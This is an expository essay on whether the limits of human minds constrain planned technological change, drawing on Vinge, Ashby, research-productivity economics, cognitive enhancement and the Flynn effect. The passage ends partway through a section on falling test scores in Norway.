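# Planned technological change and the limits of human minds

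## The claim that human minds limit planned change

Planned change is change that someone designs in advance, such as a vaccine, a bridge or a new generation of computer chips. It differs from natural selection, in which organisms vary by chance and the better-adapted variants leave more offspring, and from the unguided trial and copying that improved many traditional tools. People now change the world by design far faster than natural selection changes bodies, but every design so far has depended on human brains, which nobody has redesigned.

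Some writers conclude that planned change can go no faster or further than the human minds that design it can understand, search and check. People give this claim, called the cognitive limit, as one reason to try to improve human minds and to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could think in their place.

### Trying things in the head

Natural selection can test a variant only once it exists. An animal with slightly longer legs has to be born, live, and breed or fail to breed, so each round of testing takes a generation. People with foresight can test a design in a model first. An engineer can imagine a bridge with a thinner deck, work out that it would sag, and drop the idea before construction starts.

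In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) based a forecast on this contrast. Animals can adapt and even invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, in which the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Vinge predicted that if people create the means to run those simulations much faster, they will enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this transition the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

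That further step is a looser analogy than it first appears. Early humans gained by moving trials out of the world and into a model. Running the model faster is a different kind of gain, and it saves no time on the trials that still have to happen in the world, including those that show whether the model is any good. Vinge raised a related difficulty when he distinguished a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast from a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The cognitive limit is plainest in his description of how things might look if the Singularity never came. Machines would be very powerful, but hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further.

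### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Planned change needs designs.
2. Designs come from minds.
3. Human minds have limited memory, speed and lifespan, and there are only so many of them.
4. So planned change has a limit, unless minds improve or something else does the thinking.

Planned change needs designs by definition, but it is less clear whether good designs need minds that understand them. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, describes how the sound holes of the violin's ancestors changed over centuries from circles to the familiar f-shape, which made the air in the body resonate twice as efficiently. The pace of this change is consistent with makers copying imperfectly and keeping the more powerful instruments. Experiments also suggest that designs can improve without being understood. In one, chains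 of five students took turns adjusting four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each student saw only the previous student's last two attempts. Average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, against a possible maximum near 154, but the students' scores on a test of how the wheel worked did not improve.

Such blind refinement has a limit, though. Derex gives the example of chimpanzees that sharpen sticks with their teeth. Biting crushes and wets the fibres, so practice can sharpen the sticks only so far. A sharper spear needs a new effect, such as the cutting edge of a stone flake. Many effects are useless until someone combines them with others (springy wood doesn't help a hunter before there is a bow), so a person has to see the use before getting any benefit. Derex thinks this probably takes causal reasoning and the pursuit of distant goals.

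Others give reasoning a smaller role. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, large leaps typically come from luck and from recombining existing ideas, and rarely from working out causes. Even the results on gradual improvement are disputed. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second study with the same experimental framework in which understanding did help. If technological change comes mostly from luck and recombination, the number of minds and the contact between them matter more than how much any one mind can understand.

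Zheng and Meister surveyed human tasks from typing to memory and found that people perform them at roughly 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, it includes which key a person presses but not how hard. At that rate, a working life of 40 years, at 2,000 hours a year, comes to about 360 megabytes of choices. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. This objection matters little for planned change, since designing is mostly deliberate.

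*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) gathers some usable estimates of human memory and lifetime reading. George Miller's classic 1956 paper put working memory at seven items, plus or minus two. The size of an item depends on expertise, so a chess master can hold far more of a board in mind than a beginner can. A person who reads two books a week from age 8 to 78 will read 7,280 books.

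None of this shows where the limit is. A mind with a low output may still cause a great deal of change if its few choices start larger processes. The "unless" clause in the argument also omits tools, which increase what a person can work out without changing the brain.

### Ashby on problem-solving as selection

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), worked out how that could happen. His paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" came out in 1956, and the collection *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* reprints it. Ashby began by observing that answers are easy to generate. The identity $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to pick it out. By his calculation, if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air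 are read as a code, they spell out the identity over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child could also produce it, but could not reject the wrong versions. Solving a problem therefore means selecting the acceptable possibilities from all the others.

Ashby rejected the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He replied that medieval engineers could have said the same about work, that no machine gives out more than a man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal keeps a whole factory running, because his small effort releases a larger supply of energy. Selection can likewise happen in two stages, with a small choice leading to a larger one. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then finds that plumber among 50,000 numbers in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

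Ashby therefore drew a comparison with the steam engine. When the Romans needed more force, they could think of breeding stronger slaves. The large gain came only when James Watt and others tapped power outside the body. By the 1950s, a workman whose muscles supplied a tenth of a horsepower could use a thousand horsepower. Ashby expected intellectual power to grow in the same way, through machines that ordinary people could build.

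He took seriously how much work searching can require. Suppose a design has a thousand parts and each part has a hundred options. Checking every combination means $100^{1000}$, or $10^{2000}$, trials. A device that tests a million combinations every microsecond would still need $10^{1988}$ seconds. If the searcher can instead settle each part independently, the work shrinks to $100 \times 1000$ trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Speed therefore makes little difference to whether either search is feasible. That depends on the structure of the problem and how much the searcher already knows about it, which counts against any forecast that rests on faster thinking alone.

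Ashby also argued that searching in a model is worthwhile only if translating the problem into the model, searching there, and translating the answer back take less time in total than searching the real thing. Leverrier and Adams, for example, found Neptune in a few months with pencil, paper and mathematics, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Without a trustworthy model, people can only search the real thing. In a later piece, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby accepted that machines could be as intelligent as we please, but held that neither they nor people could exceed their capacity to receive and process information.

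### Three questions that people run together

Writers on the cognitive limit often move between these questions without notice:

- Can planned change outpace biological evolution?
- Can planned change exceed what one mind grasps?
- Can planned change exceed what all present human minds can do together?

The comparison with biology is settled. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrow points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. He used a standard measure,

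$$r = \frac{|\ln x_2 - \ln x_1|}{\Delta t},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average sizes of a trait at two dates and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. Short intervals make any change look fast, so he fitted a model that corrects for the interval. Over one year the gap is small: animal traits typically change by 1.4 per cent and artefacts by 2.2 per cent. Over a thousand years it is about 6 per cent against 42. These rates cover all cultural change, fashion and copying errors included, but deliberate modification is one of the reasons Perreault gives for expecting culture to be the faster process.

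In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) used range maps of nearly 6,000 mammal species to estimate that a typical mammal would have needed 88 million years to occupy the territory that *Homo sapiens* reached in just under 300,000, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at Exeter and took no part in the work, questioned the explanation but not the speed, telling the magazine that the cause might turn out to be cooperation, language or individual intellect.

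Planned change has also long exceeded what one mind can grasp. *The cultural evolution of technology* says of the equipment of even the simplest foraging societies that "People don't invent complex tools, populations do". How far the division of labour can extend, and with what drawbacks, remains an open question. Derex cites a study of Hollywood films in which the average crew grew from about 8 people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, and the number of distinct jobs from 7 to 283. He also describes an experiment in which people who inherited more accumulated knowledge spent longer reproducing it and had less time to add to it. In theoretical models, this burden can grow until learners spend all their time catching up and accumulation stalls. A larger team postpones that point but requires more coordination.

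The hardest question is whether planned change can exceed what all present minds could do together, because nobody knows what those minds could do if they were better organised. Evidence that a drug or a machine speeds up the work does not show that people without it would never have achieved the same result. The records of chip-making, schooling, drugs, embryo selection and AI bear on this question and on the question of speed, but mostly on speed.

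### Improve people, equip people, or replace them in the work

If human minds do limit planned change, there are three broad ways past the limit. People can improve the mind itself through schooling, nutrition, drugs, implants or genetic means, which is called cognitive enhancement. They can use tools and methods to help them think while still doing or directing the thinking themselves. This is called intelligence amplification, and the computer pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart pursued it in the early 1960s. Or people can hand the thinking to machines, which might then design better machines, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.

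Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Ashby's steam engine example suggests looking for amplification outside the body. Vinge's projects were mostly networks and interfaces, so the two disagree less than they seem to. In practice, the difficult distinction is between equipping people and replacing them. An engineer who approves a design made by a machine without being able to check it is still formally in charge of the work, but no longer understands it.

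### What IQ points and g measure

People usually express claims about improving minds in IQ points. Testers give a set of problems to a large sample, rank the results, and map the ranks onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 therefore means doing better than about 84 per cent of the sample, and 130 better than about 98 per cent. The scale has no zero and no unit of ability, so a person at 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person at 70. If everyone's ability doubled overnight, the average score on a newly standardised test would still be 100.

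Ashby wrongly treated IQ as a quantity that can be multiplied, as horsepower can. He wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the steam engine's ratio would give a worker "an I.Q of a million", which is 100 multiplied by ten thousand. He also took the complete absence of scores above 200 as a sign that human intellect has a bound. It may well have one, but IQ scores cannot show it, because the absence of such high scores follows largely from how testers build the scale. On the modern scale, a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion.

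People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as mental rotation or remembering digits. General cognitive ability, or *g*, is the common factor that analysts extract from these correlations. It summarises how people in a group differ, but does not identify what in the brain makes them differ. It also does not measure an amount of thinking power that one could add up across the people in a laboratory or compare with a computer's.

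A higher score is not the same as faster invention either. The tester already knows the answer to a test item, and the candidate has minutes to find it. An inventor faces far more possibilities, with no known answer, and often has to build something to learn whether a guess was right. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence, but he did not consider such a pair to be the superhuman mind he was forecasting. Test scores and inventiveness may also have a common cause. *Animal and human innovation* reports Muthukrishna and Henrich's argument that social life and learning from others have driven both human inventiveness and IQ. If they are right, scores and inventions could rise together without higher scores causing more invention, so anyone who claims that higher scores will speed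 up technology has to measure the technology as well.

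## Computer chips: fast progress with unimproved minds

Higher test scores need not speed up technology, so it helps to measure the technology itself. Computer chips are the best-known case where people can do this. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electronic switches called transistors. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the number rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014.

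Nobody improved the engineers' brains to achieve this, though average intelligence test scores did rise in many countries over part of the same period (see the next section). Nor could any one engineer take in a whole chip. Someone who looked at one transistor a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion of them. Chips are therefore a clear case of planned change that has gone far beyond what a single mind can grasp.

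Improving chips took more and more work, though. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### How much research each improvement takes

Bloom and his co-authors, all economists, define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. If 1,000 researchers once kept chip density growing at 35 per cent a year and it now takes 18,000, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. A working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gives the detailed figures.

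They divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired, not the number actually employed. This number of "effective researchers" therefore also reflects money that firms spent on laboratories, computers and software. For chips, they added up the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms.

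For the whole US economy, they measured output by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from more labour or more capital. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall follows directly from the rise in effort, because research productivity is defined as growth divided by research effort. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

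A national total could mislead, however. If the extra researchers were all working on new kinds of product, the effort on each product and the yield from that effort might have stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products, diseases and firms.

| Field | Measure of output | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistor density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
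| US economy | Total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |
| Maize | Yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% |
| Cotton | Yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% |
| New drugs | New molecular entities | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% |
| Listed US firms | Sales growth | Three decades | −11.1% |

Where the table gives two figures, they come from two ways of counting the research. The choice determines whether cotton is an exception among crops, and it matters even more for cancer. Each publication about clinical trials was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. If all cancer publications are counted instead, research productivity barely fell. Productivity had also risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

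The sample of firms is broader but less precise, because a firm's sales can grow for many reasons other than new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms. The main analysis left out decades in which a firm shrank, but research productivity still fell by about 9 or 10 per cent a year when that rule was relaxed.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Economists describe this pattern with a knowledge production function, a formula for how research effort turns into new technology:

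$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta S^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $dA/dt$ is how much it rises per year, $S$ is research effort, and the constant $\theta$ sets the overall scale. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If $\lambda = 1$, twice the researchers make twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further progress. A positive $\phi$ means that it helps, and a negative $\phi$ means that each advance makes the next one harder.

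Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g$:

$$g = \theta S^{\lambda} A^{-(1-\phi)}$$

If $\phi = 1$, the last term drops out and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Many models of economic growth assume this. If $\phi$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises, unless $S$ rises to make up for it. For $g$ to stay constant, the two effects have to cancel, which requires

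$$g = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\, g_S,$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of research effort. Steady growth in technology then needs steady growth in the number of researchers. A larger but fixed number is not enough.

Bloom and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and estimated $1-\phi$ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. This gives about 0.2 for chips (about 7 divided by 35) and about 3.4 for the whole economy (about 5 divided by 1.5). So each doubling of chip density cuts research productivity by about 13 per cent, while a doubling of the economy's productivity would cut it by about 90 per cent.

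By this measure, progress has become harder more slowly in chips than in the other fields. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the field moved quickly, and firms kept paying for more research because demand for better chips was so strong. But the two figures are less comparable than they look, because a doubling of chip density, which takes two years, is a very different amount of progress from a doubling of economy-wide productivity, which takes about 46.

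The formula also implies that if research effort stopped growing, progress would continue, but at a falling percentage rate. The growth rate of chip density, starting from 35 per cent a year, would halve in about 14 years, and an economy-wide growth rate of 1.5 per cent would halve in about 20.

### Whether ideas really are harder to find

None of this shows that extra researchers caused the growth. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the formula to Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014, allowing for random fluctuations and letting both exponents vary. Their best estimate of $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ was 0.245, not far from the 0.32 in the published paper. But they could not rule out that $\lambda$ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

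Research effort and productivity both rose smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data cannot show how much one contributed to the other. Erdil and colleagues got a clearer answer from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how many tests they run each day. Testing effort varied more independently of progress there, and the data favoured an effect (p = 0.004). The simple method, dividing the growth of output by the growth of input, can be rough. For Stockfish it gave 2.4, while the full model gave about 0.8.

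It is also hard to know which research to count. Erdil and colleagues report an earlier criticism by Guzey and others that the result for Moore's law changes under other reasonable measures of research effort. They add that new recruits to a field may be less productive than existing researchers. If so, part of the fall in research productivity comes from who is doing the research, and is weak evidence that the problems have become harder.

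More recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) accepted that growth takes more research than it used to, but disputed the reason. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that, on average, firms get more patents for a given amount of R&D than they used to. But the same growth in a firm's patents now comes with less growth in the firm.

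Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of that study. Patents per unit of R&D had risen by about 50 per cent since 1977, although the data were too noisy to make the rise certain, and breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. The article argues that good ideas still arrive and that the problem lies in markets, where firms with good ideas no longer win customers from weaker firms as readily as they once did.

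Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, since changes in the law can alter how many patents firms file. The market explanation also fits chips badly, because transistor density measures what engineers achieved and demand for better chips was strong throughout. The dispute matters a great deal for the economy as a whole. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more researchers or better ones. If the obstacle instead lies in markets, much of what better researchers discover will go to waste.

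### Longer training and fewer young people

One explanation for falling research productivity does rest on the limits of individual minds. In "The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man", a 2009 paper that Bloom and colleagues cite, the economist Benjamin Jones documented that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. They can shorten their training by specialising, but then they need colleagues who know the rest.

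Longer training shortens research careers, because people don't retire later to make up for it. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and stops at 65 loses an eighth of their career. In the formula, this lowers $\phi$, because each researcher adds less as existing knowledge grows. Better minds would help most directly with this part of the problem, since a person who learns faster reaches the frontier sooner.

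In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024), Charlie Harrison looked for the same burden in AI, a young field. Between 1983 and 2023, AI papers came to cite more earlier work and have more authors. Both trends fit Jones's account, though search engines would also lengthen reference lists, and email would make it easier to work together.

The formula gives another reason to worry about the supply of researchers. Research effort can grow faster than the population for a while, because a larger share of people go into research or because more countries train scientists. But that share cannot rise forever, so research effort can eventually grow only as fast as the population, unless researchers improve or machines do some of the research. In slides for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, lists population growth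 as the driving force in models of this kind.

Falling birth rates would then slow technology down. If the number of researchers levels off, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If the number shrinks steadily, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose economy-wide growth starts at 1.5 per cent, $1-\phi$ is 3.4, $\lambda$ is 1, and the number of researchers falls by half a per cent a year. The ceiling would then be roughly double the starting level of technology. The exponents are too uncertain for this to be a forecast, but it shows how the cognitive limit could start to bind even if no individual mind got worse.

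### A drug that makes every scientist 1 per cent better

If the supply of researchers is the problem, improving the existing ones looks attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008) that most discoveries help only a few fields. Relativity, for example, is of little use to a geneticist. The microscope and the computer have helped many kinds of scientist, but a better brain would help scientists in every field.

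He asked his audience to imagine a cheap, safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1 per cent. Nobody would notice the difference in one person. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, it would have about the same effect as adding 100,000 scientists. The drug's inventor would contribute more each year than Einstein or Darwin did at their peak.

In the formula, the drug raises $S$ once, by 1 per cent. If $\lambda = 1$, growth in the first year rises by a hundredth, for example from 1.5 per cent to 1.515 per cent, and Bostrom's comparison holds for that year. If $\lambda = 0.75$, a value that Bloom and colleagues use to check their results, the extra effort partly duplicates existing work and the drug is equivalent to about 75,000 average scientists instead.

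Growth gradually returns to its old rate, because further improvements become harder as technology moves ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With the economy-wide figures, half of the extra growth is gone in about 14 years. The level of technology, however, stays higher than it would have been. On a steady growth path, $S^{\lambda}A^{-(1-\phi)}$ is constant, so $A$ is proportional to $S^{\lambda/(1-\phi)}$. A 1 per cent rise in $S$ therefore raises technology by about $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ per cent in the long run.

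The lift is 0.32 per cent with Bloom and colleagues' published figure for the US economy, and about 0.25 per cent with the estimate by Erdil and colleagues. For chips, it is about 5 per cent, because $1-\phi$ is only 0.2.

The gap between chips and the economy mostly disappears when these gains are expressed as time. Research effort in the US economy grew by about 4.3 per cent a year, so it took about 12 weeks to grow by 1 per cent. The drug provides that growth at once, so the economy reaches each later level of technology about 12 weeks sooner. In chips, where research effort grew faster, the gain is about 8 weeks. A drug that made every scientist 10 per cent better would bring economy-wide progress forward by a little over two years.

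A permanent gain of 0.3 per cent in what an economy can produce is still worth an enormous sum, and the pill is cheap. Bostrom did not claim that the drug would speed up growth forever. The gain would also be larger if the number of researchers had stopped growing. In that case, with $\lambda = 1$, a 1 per cent improvement would make research run 1 per cent faster indefinitely, so a century of progress would take about 99 years.

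Researchers would have to keep improving to raise the growth rate permanently. If they became 1 per cent better every year, economy-wide growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points for as long as that continued. Because a single drug cannot produce continuing improvement, this would take a series of enhancements, each better than the last, or a technology that improves the researchers who then improve it. The hope is that AI systems that do AI research will work this way.

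Two assumptions in the example are open to doubt. The first is that a 1 per cent gain in mental performance produces 1 per cent more research. IQ points have no zero, so it isn't clear what a 1 per cent gain would be, and researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, applying for money and talking to colleagues. The second is that researchers are interchangeable. The formula adds them up, so it cannot represent an idea that one exceptional person would have but no number of average people would. If such ideas matter a great deal, a drug that helped the best scientists could be worth more than calculated.

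### Spreading the thinking over many people and tools

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna call a society a collective brain, because what it can invent depends on how many people it has and how well they learn from one another. On this view, a society can become more inventive while its members' brains stay the same. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, similarly argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them. Over the long run the second effect has usually been stronger, since technological progress has historically accelerated.

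The wheel experiment, in which students improved a design without understanding it, is a poor model for chips. The wheel had only four weights to adjust, and each attempt gave a clear score. A chip has far too many parts for people to improve it by trial and error.

Chip-making works because people can divide it up. As with Ashby's thousand-part design, settling each part separately makes the search manageable and lets different people work on different parts. A circuit designer needn't understand the factory's chemistry, as long as the factory publishes rules about what it can make and keeps to them. Each person then needs to understand only one part of the chip and how it connects to neighbouring parts.

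People have found similar ways to operate technology that would otherwise be too complicated. Sara Harrison's *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (2025) describes work on this by Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson, who study how people and organisations behave. In 1935, Boeing entered a new four-engined bomber, later called the B-17, in a US Army flying competition. It stalled after take-off and crashed, killing the pilot and another crew member. The aircraft was mechanically sound and the pilot was experienced, but flying it meant remembering too many steps at once. The Army introduced a checklist on an index card, and pilots then flew the aircraft 1.8 million miles without an accident.

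The checklist moved part of the task from memory to paper. The Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century had similarly stored complicated weaving patterns on punched cards, so weavers no longer had to memorise them. Miton and Jackson argue that such aids also make further complexity possible. Safer flying, for example, encouraged investment in more advanced aircraft and air traffic control.

But people who share a task have to keep each other informed, and Miton traces the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly to failures of coordination. Google had a milder version of the problem in 2002, when it tried to do without middle managers. Programmers took their questions and quarrels to Larry Page, one of the founders, and the company soon brought the managers back. Part of the 18-fold rise in chip research may have gone to this kind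 of coordination, though nobody has measured how much.

Most of Miton and Jackson's examples are about using technology, which is a different task from designing it. In chip design, software now handles much of the detail. An engineer describes what a circuit should do in something like a programming language. Programs turn the description into logic gates, decide where each gate goes, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. These programs run on computers that contain earlier chips, so each generation of chips helps people design the next.

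Help of this kind would show up in the formula partly as a higher $\phi$. The estimate for chips, 0.8, is high, which fits the idea that better chips make it easier to improve chips, but it also reflects everything else that engineers learned. Some of the help is also counted in $S$, because firms pay for design software and the computers that run it out of their R&D budgets, which Bloom and colleagues converted into researchers at the going wage. The 18-fold rise therefore includes machines as well as people, so it doesn't measure how much of the extra thinking people did themselves.

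## Schooling, nutrition and a century of rising test scores

While chip-makers kept progress going by adding researchers and machines, human minds also seemed to improve, at least as measured by intelligence tests. In dozens of countries, later generations scored higher than earlier ones. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s. People planned several of its likely causes, such as compulsory schooling and iodised salt, though nobody planned the rise as a whole. The twentieth century is therefore the largest trial so far of raising measured ability across whole populations.

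### How much scores rose

Testers reset the average score to 100 whenever they update a test, so the rise appears only when researchers score a new generation by an older generation's standards. If today's 18-year-olds average 103 by the standards of ten years ago, the average for that age has risen 3 points in a decade.

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people and test dates from 1909 to 2013. The gains differed by type of test:

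| Type of test | Typical task | IQ points gained per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continue a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Rotate a cube in the mind | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Vocabulary and general knowledge | 2.1 |

Full-scale IQ scores rose by 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, a total of about 30 points, or two standard deviations. Taken at face value, this would put the average person of 1909 in the bottom 2 or 3 per cent in 2013. Most adults in 1909 managed farms, trades and households, so a score of 70 by modern standards cannot have meant for them what it means today.

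The rise was uneven. Full-scale scores climbed by about 0.7 points a year between the world wars, but by only 0.2 points a year during the Second World War. Gains recovered afterwards but have slowed since the 1970s. Scores on tests of crystallised intelligence barely rose between 1987 and 2011.

Television and computers cannot have caused the rapid gains in test scores of the 1920s and 1930s. They also don't explain the gains in rural Kenya, where scores rose by 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 although few people had access to modern media. Smaller families are an unlikely cause, since Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where birth rates were higher. Adults gained more than children, which suggests that something after early childhood mattered, such as longer schooling. But researchers have found gains even in infants, which is consistent with better nutrition and fewer infections.

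### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, partly because children who score well stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore used only studies designed to remove this effect. It pooled 142 estimates from three kinds of study, covering more than 600,000 people.

Some studies use the cut-off date for starting school to separate the effect of school from the effect of age, because two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a full year of schooling. These studies give the largest gain, 5.2 IQ points per year of school. However, the children were only about 10 when tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

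Other studies use changes in schooling laws. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared the later military test scores of more than 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year. Across all such reforms, the average gain was 2.1 points, with no sign of fading by the age of 71. But these reforms affect only pupils who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed, so they provide little evidence about people who were going to university anyway.

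The remaining studies compare adults who had similar scores as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. They estimate a gain of 1.2 points per year of education, with a smaller gain in old age. But a single childhood test measures ability imprecisely. Of two children with the same score, the one who goes on to university was probably already somewhat more able, and that difference is wrongly counted as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the calculation allows for this imprecision.

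The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of schooling researchers get most of. It is also unclear whether the gains add up over the years. If they did, five extra years at 2 points each would account for about a third of the century's 30-point rise.

### Iodine and lead

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, and a shortage early in pregnancy permanently damages the fetus's brain. In the United States, soils around the Great Lakes and in the Northwest contained little iodine, and many people there had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Iodised salt went on sale in 1924 and spread across the country within about two years.

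Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013) used this sudden change as a natural experiment in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*. Army doctors had recorded goitre among recruits in the First World War, which showed where iodine was scarce. The economists studied more than 2 million men, born before and after 1924, who enlisted around the Second World War. The Army had tested these men but rarely kept their scores. Because it sent higher scorers to the Air Forces for much of the war, the economists used assignment to the Air Forces as a stand-in for a high score.

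In the quarter of districts with the most goitre, men born just after iodisation became 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to join the Air Forces, relative to men from other districts. The average chance of joining was about 14 per cent. Feyrer and his co-authors concluded that iodine had raised IQ by about 15 points in these districts. That would be an average gain of about 3.5 points nationwide, roughly a decade's worth of the Flynn effect.

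The rise in Air Forces assignments is clearer than the size of the IQ gain it implies. In the economists' model of how the Army chose men, a 15-point gain would raise the chance of joining the Air Forces by 4.1 percentage points. Their lowest estimate of the rise corresponds to a gain of about 9 points, and their highest is more than a 30-point gain would produce. They settled on 15 partly because earlier research had found a gap of 13.5 points between groups with and without enough iodine.

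Iodised salt also did harm. A sudden supply of iodine can make a long-deprived thyroid dangerously overactive, and Feyrer and colleagues attribute at least 10,000 deaths between 1925 and 1942 to the salt, mostly among older people.

Lead also harms developing brains. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that limits on lead in paint and petrol have added 4 to 5 IQ points in the United States since the 1970s. This estimate rests largely on lead exposure falling as scores rose, so other changes in the same decades could explain part of the gain. A 2012 study by Ferrie, Rolf and Troesken, which Feyrer and colleagues cite, made a better comparison. Some American cities had lead water pipes, and the chemistry of the local water affected how much lead dissolved from them. Army recruits exposed to more lead in this way had lower test scores. But industry had introduced much of the lead, so removing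 it partly restored what earlier generations had lost.

### Falling scores in Norway and elsewhere

In several countries, test scores are now falling after a long rise. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries, and a broader one that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas.

Norway has the most informative records because the military tested most young men. Average scores rose for decades, then began to fall among men born after 1975. Some researchers have blamed such declines on genes, arguing that people with lower scores have more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, checked this explanation by comparing brothers born between 1962 and 1991.

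Full brothers each get a random half of each parent's genes, so on average a younger brother has the same genetic potential as an older one. If scores were falling because of immigration or who was having children, the mix of families would change, but brothers in the same family would show no trend. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that the rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared between brothers. Birth order cannot explain this pattern, since younger brothers gained during the rise and lost ground during the decline.

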